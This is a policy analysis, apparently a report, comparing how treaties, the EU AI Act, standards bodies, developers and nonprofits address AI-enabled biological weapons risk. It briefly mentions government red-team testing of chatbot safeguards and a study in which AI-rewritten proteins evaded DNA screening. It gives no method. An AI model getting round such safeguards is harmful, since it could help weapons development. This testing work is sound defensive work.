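The OPCW's authority also extends partly into biology. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a frog toxin. Arias replied that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people is a chemical weapon, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory. The biological toxins ricin and saxitoxin are already on the Chemical Weapons Convention's strictest list. A new toxin made with a protein-design tool could therefore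 fall under both that treaty, which has inspectors, and the BWC, while a virus would fall only under the BWC.

Members have been slow to act on the advice. Korczynski (2026), Germany's deputy permanent representative, welcomed the OPCW's new post of AI adviser and looked forward to concrete steps on the recommendations. India (2026) wanted member states to consult first on how the recommendations would work and what they would cost. As a model for using AI under the treaty, it promoted the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of resources for responsible AI that several countries endorsed at the New Delhi summit.

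On the four-step scale, the OPCW's work on AI misuse counts as a recommendation. Because of its size and independence, the OPCW had earlier and more detailed advice than the BWC, but it has no more power than the BWC to give AI companies orders. A future BWC organisation with the same structure would probably have the same limit unless its members also agreed on duties for developers.

### The European Union

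The European Union could impose such duties because its members have given it the power to make binding law. The European Parliament and the member states' governments approved its AI Act by vote, and approval by the governments required only a large majority. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025.

The strictest of these rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers must test these models (including by trying to make them misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. These duties apply to any company that puts such a model on the European market, wherever the company is based, and they cover open-weight models too. The Act exempts less powerful open-weight models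 from some documentation requirements.

The Act's binding articles do not mention biological weapons, but its preamble does, in a passage on risks that "international approaches" have identified. The preamble's wording on how AI might make such weapons easier to develop is almost the same as in the G7's code of conduct of October 2023. This is good evidence that the voluntary code influenced a binding law and helped to supply the list of dangers that regulators now use.

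A code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, explains what developers can do to comply. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies, researchers and civil society. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are one of four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess. The company has to go through several steps:

- It writes a safety framework and defines levels of risk, including the level it will not accept.
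- It tests the model and considers how somebody could misuse it, normally with help from independent evaluators.
- It adds safeguards until it can justify treating the remaining risk as acceptable.
- It sends a report on the model to the EU's AI Office by the time of release, and updates it when the risk changes materially.

The safety framework resembles the one companies promised in Seoul, but a regulator can now ask to see it. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed. So did Mistral and IBM, neither of which was on METR's list of companies with a published framework after Seoul. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

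The Commission could not fine developers for breaking these rules in the first year, because its enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026. It may demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

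These rules meet the definition of an operative safeguard, but the EU has set no common threshold for how much help with a biological weapon is too much. Each developer proposes its own. Much of what developers tell the AI Office is confidential, so the public has to rely on summaries and the regulator's judgement. The Act also excludes military and national security uses, so it addresses a government's weapons programme no better than the summit declarations did.

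The largest gap is in biological design tools. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a model usually counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can produce language, or images or video from text. A model that designs proteins does not normally meet the second condition, however much computing power went into it. The Act also exempts models developed solely for scientific research. The duties on biological risk therefore fall on companies that make chatbots and seldom on the makers of specialised tools.

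The EU may address part of this gap by regulating DNA synthesis, the step that turns a design into a physical object. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences and check that customers have a legitimate need. It would also cover the benchtop machines that let laboratories make their own DNA. If the law passes in that form, it will apply even to suppliers that decline to join voluntary schemes. Until the Parliament and the member states adopt it, it is not binding and counts on the scale as a recommendation to legislators.

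### The screening standard and the Australia Group

In 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, published ISO 20688-2, a standard that covers the screening of DNA orders. It is mostly about quality in making gene fragments, genes and genomes, but it also has biosecurity requirements. Suppliers that follow it check ordered sequences for known dangers and check who is ordering them.

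ISO was able to agree on the standard partly because of how it makes decisions. A draft standard passes if two-thirds of the participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. ISO also uses the word "consensus", but defines it as general agreement without sustained opposition on important points. One objecting country could not have stopped the standard as Russia stopped the BWC's plan in December 2024. The subject was also narrower and more technical than anything in the BWC's draft report, and suppliers had been screening orders voluntarily for years.

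The drawback of this easier procedure is that no supplier has to follow the standard unless a law, a research funder or a customer's contract requires it. Otherwise it is a recommendation, put into practice only by suppliers that choose to apply it and let an auditor check. It also gives a government that wants to regulate DNA synthesis a text to start from, which neither the WHO's framework nor any summit declaration provides in comparable detail.

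The Australia Group is an informal arrangement between 42 countries and the EU, which agree on lists of chemicals, pathogens, equipment and technology and control exports of them under their own laws. It works by consensus, like the BWC, but its members broadly agree that export controls are legitimate. China, Russia and Iran do not belong. Some countries outside the group see its controls as the obstacle to trade that they complain about under Article X of the BWC.

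The group's lists include certain machines for making DNA. Before 2022, its members also added software that operates these machines and can design genetic elements for them to build. That software is the closest item on the lists to a biological design tool. By the end of 2025, the group had not added AI models or design tools in general, and had at most mentioned them.

Adding them would be difficult because the group's software controls do not apply to programs in the public domain, and most of the design tools with high potential for misuse are fully open source. A government cannot usefully require a licence to export a file that anybody can already download. Equipment is easier to control. In January 2025 the United States introduced its own controls on some advanced laboratory instruments, partly because the instruments produce the kind of data needed to train biological AI models.

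### Developers, governments and nonprofits

AI developers can act fastest because they control their own models. On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with classifiers, separate programs that monitor a conversation and block help with biological and other weapons of mass destruction. This measure counts as in effect because outsiders can test the classifiers by trying to get past them, though the company can change them at will.

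Some developers restrict access to their models. In November 2024 Google DeepMind offered the weights of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, only to academic researchers who applied. Commercial interests were probably a large part of the reason. The restriction had a limited effect because other groups released similar open models within weeks.

Governments have tested both models and their safeguards. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the UK AI Security Institute had looked for ways around the protections against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The testing was voluntary, but OpenAI said it had fixed weaknesses that the testers found. The summits deserve some credit for this work, because the institute grew out of a body that Britain announced around the time of the Bletchley summit.

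Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk of AI models giving expert-level help with biological weapons, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. The law does not prescribe particular safeguards, but a company that breaks its own published framework can face a fine, unlike one that breaks the promises made at Seoul.

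Nonprofits have mostly worked on DNA screening. IBBIS, a Geneva organisation that grew out of NTI's work, gives suppliers free screening software. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft, with IBBIS among its partners, reported that AI tools could rewrite dangerous proteins so that screening programs missed many of them. After updates, the programs caught on average 97% of the rewritten sequences judged most likely to work. Screening is in effect wherever suppliers use the software, but it cannot stop dangerous orders placed with suppliers that do not screen.

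The table compares these cases. Its last column lists what each one had that at least one of the BWC, the WHO and the summits lacked.

| Case | In effect by late 2026 | Grade | What it had |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW advice on AI | 16 recommendations, March 2026 | Recommendation | A standing science board and a director who can appoint experts |
| OPCW controls on chemicals | 200 industry inspections in 2025 | Operating measure, older than the AI work | Inspectors and binding duties that reach industry |
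| EU AI Act and code of practice | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 | Operating measure for large general-purpose models | Majority voting, a regulator and fines |
| EU Biotech Act | A proposal, December 2025 | Recommendation until adopted | A route to binding law on DNA suppliers |
| ISO 20688-2 | A published standard, 2024 | Recommendation, or operating measure where a supplier applies it and an auditor checks | Majority voting and a narrow technical subject |
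| Australia Group | Controls on pathogens and equipment | At most a mention for AI models; operating measure for listed goods | Like-minded members with export laws |
| Anthropic's classifiers | Filters on Claude Opus 4 from May 2025 | Operating measure | Direct control of the model |
| AlphaFold 3 access terms | Weights for approved academics from November 2024 | Operating measure with limited effect | Direct control of the model |
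| UK government testing | Tests of OpenAI's safeguards, reported in September 2025 | Operating measure, voluntary | Technical staff with access to models |
| California's SB 53 | Duties since January 2026 | Operating measure | Jurisdiction over leading developers |
| DNA screening software | Updates against AI-designed proteins, reported in October 2025 | Operating measure where suppliers use it | Engineers working directly with suppliers |

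## Why so few safeguards: the explanations tested

By late 2026, most of the measures in operation against AI-enabled biological risk came from the European Union, California, a British testing institute and AI developers. The summits had contributed to some of these measures and the WHO had given general advice, but the BWC's members had adopted no decision on AI. Diplomats, observers and analysts give seven explanations for this record: the consensus rule, the dispute over technology sharing, a shortage of staff and scientific advice, treaties that bind states but not the companies that own the models, the slow pace of meetings, knowledge that only a few firms and governments have, and those governments' preference for acting alone or in small groups.

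Each explanation implies something about where safeguards should have appeared. For example, if the need for consensus is the main obstacle, bodies that can act without it should have done much better. The table compares five settings on the features that matter most. Because the cases are few and differ in several ways at once, the comparison can weaken an explanation more easily than prove one.

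| Setting | Can one government block a text? | Scientific advice | Power over AI companies | Furthest step on AI misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BWC | Yes | No standing body | None directly | No agreed measure |
| WHO guidance | No | Staff and an advisory group | None | Recommendation |
| AI summits | No, but it can refuse to sign | An international expert report | None, but companies can make promises | Commitment, partly kept |
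| OPCW | Not an expert study | A board of 25 experts | None directly | Recommendation |
| EU | Not the AI Act | The AI Office and outside experts | Binding duties and fines | Operating measure |

### One government's objection

Critics of consensus argue that it gives every government a veto. In CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026), Guthrie concluded that a few delegations were holding up progress. He considered this fair because the vast majority of the delegates he had spoken to supported the whole package, even though all of them could name something in it that they would have left out.

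Russia's objection in December 2024 fits this explanation because it stopped a plan with wide support. The 2023 annual meeting also fits. CBW Events (2024) calls it a lost opportunity because procedural disputes took it over.

But Russia blocked an advisory body, not a control on AI. Guthrie's reports record no proposal to test or restrict AI models, so there was none to veto. Diplomats may have withheld such proposals because they expected an objection. That effect could be large, but it would not appear in public records.

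The WHO and the summits are a better test, because neither needed every government's agreement. The WHO's staff could have written firmer guidance in 2022 but chose words such as "can" and "may". The hosts in Paris and New Delhi could have published a strong text on biological weapons for willing governments to sign, but the texts they published left biology out. Removing the veto is therefore not enough to produce safeguards.

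The effect of the consensus rule is also hard to separate from that of hostility between the governments that use it. The BWC's members worked by consensus in the 1990s too, and still negotiated a detailed draft protocol. SIPRI describes Russia's recent conduct in the treaty's meetings as part of a "campaign to undermine the international architecture against biological weapons". Members who wanted to bypass Russia could have called a vote at a Special Conference, but most were unwilling to. A hostile government needs the consensus rule to block a decision, and the rule does much less damage when no government is hostile. Both conditions held throughout 2022 to 2026, so it is impossible to tell from the record how much each contributed.

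### The parallel case of autonomous weapons

Another Geneva conference gives clearer evidence on the effects of consensus decision-making. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified, restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, and its members also decide by consensus. At their review conference in November 2026, seven countries proposed negotiating rules on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control. One of the seven was Brazil, whose ambassador, Frederico Meyer, also chaired the BWC's Working Group.

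*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a detailed, almost hour-by-hour account of how the draft's wording changed. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, so he is not a neutral observer. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday night, the majority gave up the word "protocol" and accepted "instrument", which need not be binding.

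At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still contained the word "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three both had been removed, and the members agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

Izumi Nakamitsu called the result a "significant achievement", though she allowed that people could take a more negative view, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). In NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), negotiators defended it as better than nothing and as proof that the UN's disarmament process could still work. Campaigners were scathing, and the headline of Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) ends with "We must take the issue elsewhere".

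In this case, unlike in the BWC's record, governments had a specific proposal for rules on AI and most of them supported it, but the need for consensus reduced it in five days to an agreement to keep talking. Some tactics were the same in both forums. In November 2024, Russia would confirm the conventional weapons meeting's rules of procedure only with limits on observers, which forced the members to meet informally, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting made informal due to Russia’s objections to civil society* (2024). Russian delegates had held up the BWC's annual meeting over the same issue a year earlier.

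The motives, however, were different. Russia and the United States are developing these weapons and want no restrictions on doing so. A majority could have written a stronger treaty without them, but it would not have bound either country. BTW Media reported that the United States and China did not sign the principles agreed at a summit in Spain on military AI, where signing was voluntary. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the situation a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments like the idea of responsible AI but fear losing ground to rivals that ignore it. No government openly wants amateurs to be able to make pathogens. Governments might therefore object less to the substance of an agreement on AI and biology, but it would still have to go through the same procedure.

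### The dispute over technology sharing

States have disagreed over Article X for decades. *BWC Article X* (2025), an interview study, traces the article to a draft that Bulgaria and other Soviet allies submitted in 1971, with language much like that of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The article was not controversial then, but many developing countries came to see it as half of a "grand bargain" in which they gave up biological weapons in return for access to biology. In the verification talks of the 1990s, delegates fought so fiercely over export controls that the dispute may have delayed progress on other subjects.

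Delegates had time to spare in the science sessions of both August 2023 and August 2025, so this dispute had not used up the time for science. It did take up time on the last day of the December 2025 session, when delegates spent nearly the whole plenary on the cooperation mechanism, according to Guthrie (2025). But by then they were editing a draft that did not name AI.

The dispute has done more harm by tying the two mechanisms together. Governments that care about cooperation will not let the scientific body go ahead alone. In August 2026 delegates reordered paragraphs so that the decisions on the two mechanisms would mirror each other. CBW Events took this as a sign of how closely the delegates linked the two politically. A disagreement about sanctions can therefore delay advice on AI even if the delegates all agree about AI.

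The underlying disagreement may be narrower than it sounds in speeches. *BWC Article X* draws on interviews with 48 people between June 2024 and January 2025, including 29 who worked on or with BWC delegations. Interviewees from every regional group broadly supported export controls. Many thought that Article III, on preventing transfers for weapons, and Article X were "two sides of the same coin", and one independent expert accused certain governments of stoking the tension for political purposes. The sample was not representative, and the 13 delegations that declined to take part may have included some of the angriest.

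The complaints also have some substance. Interviewees acknowledged that suppliers may avoid a country under sanctions even where an exemption exists, and official figures on refused licences do not count orders that nobody tried to place. The treaty's database for matching needs with help held 76 requests and 30 offers, but no interviewee could name a partnership that had come out of it.

The summits have no Article X, but their texts on biology still became weaker, so this explanation is incomplete. A milder form of the same disagreement did reach the summits, where the New Delhi declaration favoured wider access to AI for science without a caveat for biology. At the WHO, a dispute over sharing pathogens and the benefits from their use delayed the Pandemic Agreement. Governments with less technology will probably ask for access in any forum that takes up the subject, and they would be hard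 to persuade to join an agreement on AI and biology that offered them nothing.

### Too few people and slow meetings

António Guterres is the most prominent person to blame weak institutions. In his message to the BWC's members on 7 December 2026, he noted that the treaty has no permanent body to assess science, no mechanism for cooperation and no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). NTI adds that many delegations have too few people to follow every subject, and that new mechanisms will matter only if governments give them money and expertise.

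The Geneva talks are short of experts. Thirty-three experts from developing countries could attend in August 2026 because five governments and the EU paid for a sponsorship programme. Richer countries can run short too. When Meyer wanted to hold talks on some spare days in December 2025, Belgium replied that its experts had already gone home. Meyer suggested they follow online, but Russia blocked this because the talks were informal, according to CBW Events (2025).

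More money would help, but the OPCW has a far larger budget than the BWC and still has not gone beyond recommendations on the misuse of AI. The WHO is larger than either, and its dual-use guidance barely mentions AI.

Politics also partly explains why the BWC has so few resources. Its members decide by consensus how many staff to hire and how many days to meet, so a government that wants a weak treaty can keep both low. The annual meeting, for example, lasts only three days under a 2022 decision quoted in UNODA's *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025).

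That calendar supports Meyer's complaint, reported by ABC News, that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy" and "diplomats are very slow." He was talking about autonomous weapons at the conventional weapons conference, but the complaint applies at least as well to his work on the BWC. Even on generous assumptions, the BWC's planned experts would need nine months to report on a new model, and its developer might have released two more by then.

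Slowness is a much bigger problem for advice about a particular model than for rules. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its duties for general-purpose models applied only from August 2025. The Act still works because it covers any model trained with more than a certain amount of computation, including models that didn't exist when legislators voted. The BWC's own ban has lasted half a century because it names no technology. If slow meetings were the main obstacle, neither rule would have worked. Governments can set a duty slowly, provided that somebody with the power to apply it can keep up with the technology afterwards.

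### Treaties for states, models in companies

Article IV leaves each government to decide what to require of the people and firms on its territory. Companies build and own nearly all the leading AI models, so a BWC decision would affect those models only after a government had turned it into a law, licence or contract.

If this explanation is right, safeguards should appear where an institution can give orders to developers or where developers take part. The evidence fits well. The EU and California can fine companies, and both have measures in force. Most of the companies that made promises at Seoul have published safety frameworks, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind restricted their own systems without waiting for any government. The BWC and the OPCW cannot directly fine developers or restrict their systems, and neither has changed how an AI model behaves.

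This explanation can be overstated, because a treaty between states can regulate private companies through national law. OPCW inspectors visit private chemical companies' sites because governments agreed on what the companies must declare and passed laws to enforce it. In the interviews on Article X, several people stressed that their governments do not control private firms and cannot compel them to make particular transfers, such as selling equipment abroad. But governments can much more easily forbid a sale or require a test first, and they routinely do.

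BWC members have no agreed list of what a government should ask of an AI developer and have not tried to write one. They could do so through an additional understanding on Article IV, but that would need consensus. This is one reason it is hard to treat company ownership as a cause separate from the consensus rule.

In an August 2026 article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), technology policy specialist James Lewis warned that letting well-meaning business leaders take part as equals with states "risks turning negotiations into seminars". The record of the summits is evidence against his view, because the promises companies made at Seoul led to more practical change than any of the declarations governments signed among themselves. However, the companies wrote their own thresholds and assess their own performance.

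### Knowledge that few people hold

Developers know the most about what their models can do, and a few governments have tested the models in private. Some of the results are dangerous to publish. Diplomats from other countries may therefore lack the information they need to write a precise rule, even if they want one. Less direct testimony supports this explanation than the others, partly because people who hold secret test results seldom discuss them.

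Lewis gives the best argument for this explanation, although he makes it for another purpose. He writes that a useful agreement would need specific performance thresholds, and that nobody yet understands AI well enough to set lasting ones. He draws a comparison with the Missile Technology Control Regime, whose members restrict missile exports by range and payload. Engineers can measure both, but there is no comparable unit for how much a chatbot helps someone grow a virus.

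The Seoul ministers ran into this problem or a similar one. They hoped to propose thresholds before the Paris summit, but the Paris declaration contained none. The EU avoided it by basing its threshold on the amount of computation used in training, which is easy to measure but is a poor guide to biological risk, and then left each developer to define unacceptable risk. We would expect both outcomes if the necessary knowledge were scarce.

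Other evidence weakens this explanation. The experts who met in Trieste in 2024 discussed AI and biology in useful detail using public information, and the international AI safety reports have been free to read since that year. A BWC delegate did not need secret information to propose that governments require developers to test for biological misuse. The members had also made little effort to learn from the companies, beyond a short briefing in August 2026.

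Diplomats' lack of practical experience may have mattered more than their lack of access to secret information. In February 2026 Guthrie found their inexperience with scientific advice "palpable" in some of what they said. Secrecy is a good explanation for why no danger threshold was agreed, but it does not explain why BWC members failed to set up a committee.

### Acting alone or in small groups

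Lewis also argues that every extra participant makes a deal harder to reach, and that talks should not begin at the United Nations. Many people who are more hopeful about an agreement share this view. A Brookings article recommends that American and Chinese officials discuss a short list of "narrowly defined AI model risks", including help with biological weapons, as technical problems, and keep these talks separate from any on export controls or joint regulation.

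If governments do more in small groups, the texts those groups produce should be more specific on biology. The G7's code of conduct supports this, since it addressed biological weapons much more plainly than the 28-country declaration at Bletchley. The Seoul ministers were also more specific than the larger groups that met in Paris and New Delhi.

The smallest group, the United States and China, is the exception. They set up a dialogue and an incident channel in September 2026, and neither government mentioned biology in its account of the agreement. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, offers a reason. It considers military AI the easiest subject for the two countries to make progress on, because both want to avoid unintended escalation, while distrust over COVID-19 complicates talks on the misuse of AI. Distrust between members can still hinder a small group that avoids Russian or Iranian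 objections.

American policy is the clearest sign of a preference for acting alone. The Trump administration refused the Paris declaration, opposed the UN's scientific panel and rejected international control of AI. But it has also proposed an AI verification system for the BWC. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) describes this as a chance to strengthen the treaty if its members would shift their positions. The preference is therefore selective, and Washington seems more willing to use a treaty against other governments' weapons than to let one govern American models.

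Some governments may have turned to small groups because the large ones had failed. That is plausible for biology, since the Biological Weapons Convention protocol talks collapsed in 2001. But it cannot be the whole reason, because the United States also stayed out of the Paris text and the principles in Spain, where no other government could have blocked it.

### Which explanations hold up

If Russia had let the December 2024 plan go through, a Special Conference could have created the advisory body in 2025, and its experts might have published a first report by the end of 2026. That would have been a real gain for the treaty, but it would still have ranked as a commitment that governments had kept on the four-step scale, because no developer, supplier or laboratory would have had to do anything differently.

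The BWC has no advisory body mainly because it works by consensus at a time of great hostility between governments, and Article X gives several of them a reason to hold out. Thin staffing and short meetings made agreement even harder. These problems don't explain why the texts that governments did adopt at the WHO and the AI summits changed so little.

The best-supported explanation for the shortage of safeguards is the lack of authority over developers. It is the only explanation that holds in all five settings in the table. Every AI measure in operation came from those who controlled a model or a supply of DNA, from testers and engineers they gave access to, or from a public authority that could regulate whoever controlled the model or supply.

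But international bodies lack this authority because governments have not given it to them, and the governments that matter most are those of the countries where the developers are based. The evidence does not show how much the limits of the instruments explain how few safeguards there are, and how much the preferences of these few governments do. It is also nearly impossible to separate the effect of a firm's control of its model from the effect of its knowledge of the model, because the same firm has both.

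The next two years may help test these explanations. If the 2027 Review Conference creates the advisory body and governments still ask nothing of developers after reading its reports, the need for consensus will look like a smaller part of the problem. If several governments use those reports to write similar rules, the lack of scientific advice will look more important than the record so far suggests.

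### Whether this is the right test

Some defenders of the BWC would object to this analysis. They argue that the treaty's main achievement is the norm against biological weapons, which underlies the national laws that put it into practice. Guthrie gives the treaty much of the credit for the limited spread of these weapons, and Guterres told the members on 7 December that it had helped prevent catastrophe for more than 50 years.

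This argument has a lot of merit. No government today admits to having biological weapons or claims a right to them, and such a widely accepted ban makes it easier to pass criminal laws, refuse exports and isolate an offender. Predictions of rapid spread have also been wrong before, which is a reason for a little caution about predictions involving AI.

However, the norm has not always restrained governments. The Soviet Union, one of the three countries that keep the treaty's official records, ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining. The norm has also led more readily to bans than to oversight. An article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center cites a 2021 index in which 94% of countries had no national oversight measures for dual-use research. That share may have fallen since the WHO's framework, but oversight matters because AI-enabled risk would have to be managed in laboratories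 and design tools.

Nobody can say how much of the restraint is due to the treaty. Lewis has a rival explanation, which is that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, since they are unpredictable and may infect the attacker. In his view AI does not change this. His history is too tidy. He mentions only attacks on a salad bar and a subway car, which leaves out the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 and Japan's use of plague in China during the Second World War. (The well-known subway attack, in Tokyo in 1995, used a nerve agent.)

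Still, fear of infecting its own side gives an army good reason to avoid a contagious weapon, with or without a treaty. That fear matters much less to someone who does not expect to survive or does not care who dies. The norm and the practical drawbacks explain the behaviour of states fairly well. The past 50 years are less reassuring about individuals, because for most of that time very few had the skills to make a biological weapon, and AI may be changing that. The norm is a valuable foundation, but it predates 2022 and is not a response to AI.

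Another objection is that summits and treaty meetings exist to set agendas, which others should turn into rules. This is largely right for the summits, which had effects beyond their declarations. The preamble of the EU's AI Act reused the G7's wording on weapons, the Seoul deadline pushed several companies to publish safety frameworks sooner, and the Bletchley summit led to regular scientific reports.

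The agenda-setting defence is weaker for the WHO and the BWC. The WHO brought dual-use research to the attention of many institutions, but neither the EU's code of practice nor any company's policy is known to have based its section on biological AI on WHO guidance. BWC meetings have brought AI to diplomats' attention, mostly through side events, but the draft report does not mention it.

### The argument over remedies

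News in August 2026 that American researchers had designed new viruses with AI led to more calls for an international agreement. Lewis's article replied to these calls, which he considered premature and described as "an expression of emotion and concern rather than an effective policy proposal". He argued that an agreement needs a shared sense of danger, like the one the Cuban Missile Crisis gave American and Soviet leaders. It also needs governments that want to deal with the danger and a small number of participants. He thought China and Russia were unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously, and that China might negotiate only to slow the United States down.

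He considered two possible agreements. In one, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents would promise not to use AI in research on advanced biological weapons, but he thought such a promise unlikely for now. The other would set performance thresholds. For the time being, he preferred to amend existing agreements such as the BWC.

That preference is hard to reconcile with the rest of Lewis's argument. A BWC amendment would go before 190 states parties, many more than he thinks can negotiate usefully, and would bind only those that accepted it. An additional understanding would be quicker, but Russia or any other member could block it. Lewis argues persuasively that a grand treaty on AI and biology is unlikely soon, but he does not show that working through the existing treaty would be easier.

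Many of the people calling for action want something more modest than Lewis implies. Before the Beijing summit of May 2026, an article in Tech Policy Press urged the United States to seek common ground with China so that AI models do not help "bad actors" acquire biological or chemical weapons. It did not call for the presidents to negotiate specific outcomes, only to begin building a common understanding. The Brookings proposal to share tools and methods is similarly modest. Neither proposal would need a treaty or a threshold, so most of Lewis's objections do not apply.

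R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* accepts talks but warns against signing anything. Its example is the naval treaty that limited battleships after the First World War. The United States and Britain designed their fleets around the limits, and when Japan withdrew in 1934, they had lost time to a rival that could now build freely. The Soviet breach of the BWC is a good reason to take the warning seriously.

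However, a country that gives up battleships is weaker if its rival cheats, whereas one whose companies block AI help with pathogens protects its own population whatever its rival does. A filter on a few dangerous subjects also has little effect on work in other fields. The naval comparison fits restrictions on design tools better, because many honest scientists use those tools and would be hindered.

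Supporters of the BWC's reforms want to finish what the Working Group started. NTI sees the 2027 Review Conference as a chance to keep up with advances in biology, and Khotcholava wants measures that cover AI along with older threats. Their strongest argument is that delegates have already agreed on most of the text and would lose four years of work if they abandoned it. The reforms would give every member access to scientific advice, which no other proposal does. But they would not restrict any AI model, and their supporters should not suggest that they would.

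In CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), Guthrie, who has heard individual delegates wonder about using a different forum, suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol. Its remit would cover investigations of alleged attacks and scientific advice to support them, and there would be no need to balance this against a mechanism for cooperation.

The move would remove the Article X problem but leave most of the others. Russia and Iran also belong to the protocol. It has no secretariat or regular meetings, so governments would have to build even more from scratch than under the BWC. Because the protocol covers only the use of weapons, its experts would have good grounds to study how investigators might trace a pathogen designed with AI, but weaker grounds to ask whether a new model helps people make one. The protocol could usefully supplement the BWC, but if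 it replaced the BWC, the work would concentrate on the period after an attack.

Campaigners against autonomous weapons also want to move negotiations to a different forum. The treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions are encouraging precedents. Governments negotiated them outside the conventional weapons convention, without the consent of the major military powers, and they changed the behaviour of many armies. A similar treaty on biological AI could bind willing governments to common rules for the DNA suppliers and design tools found in many countries. It would do much less about the leading general-purpose AI models unless the United States and China joined.
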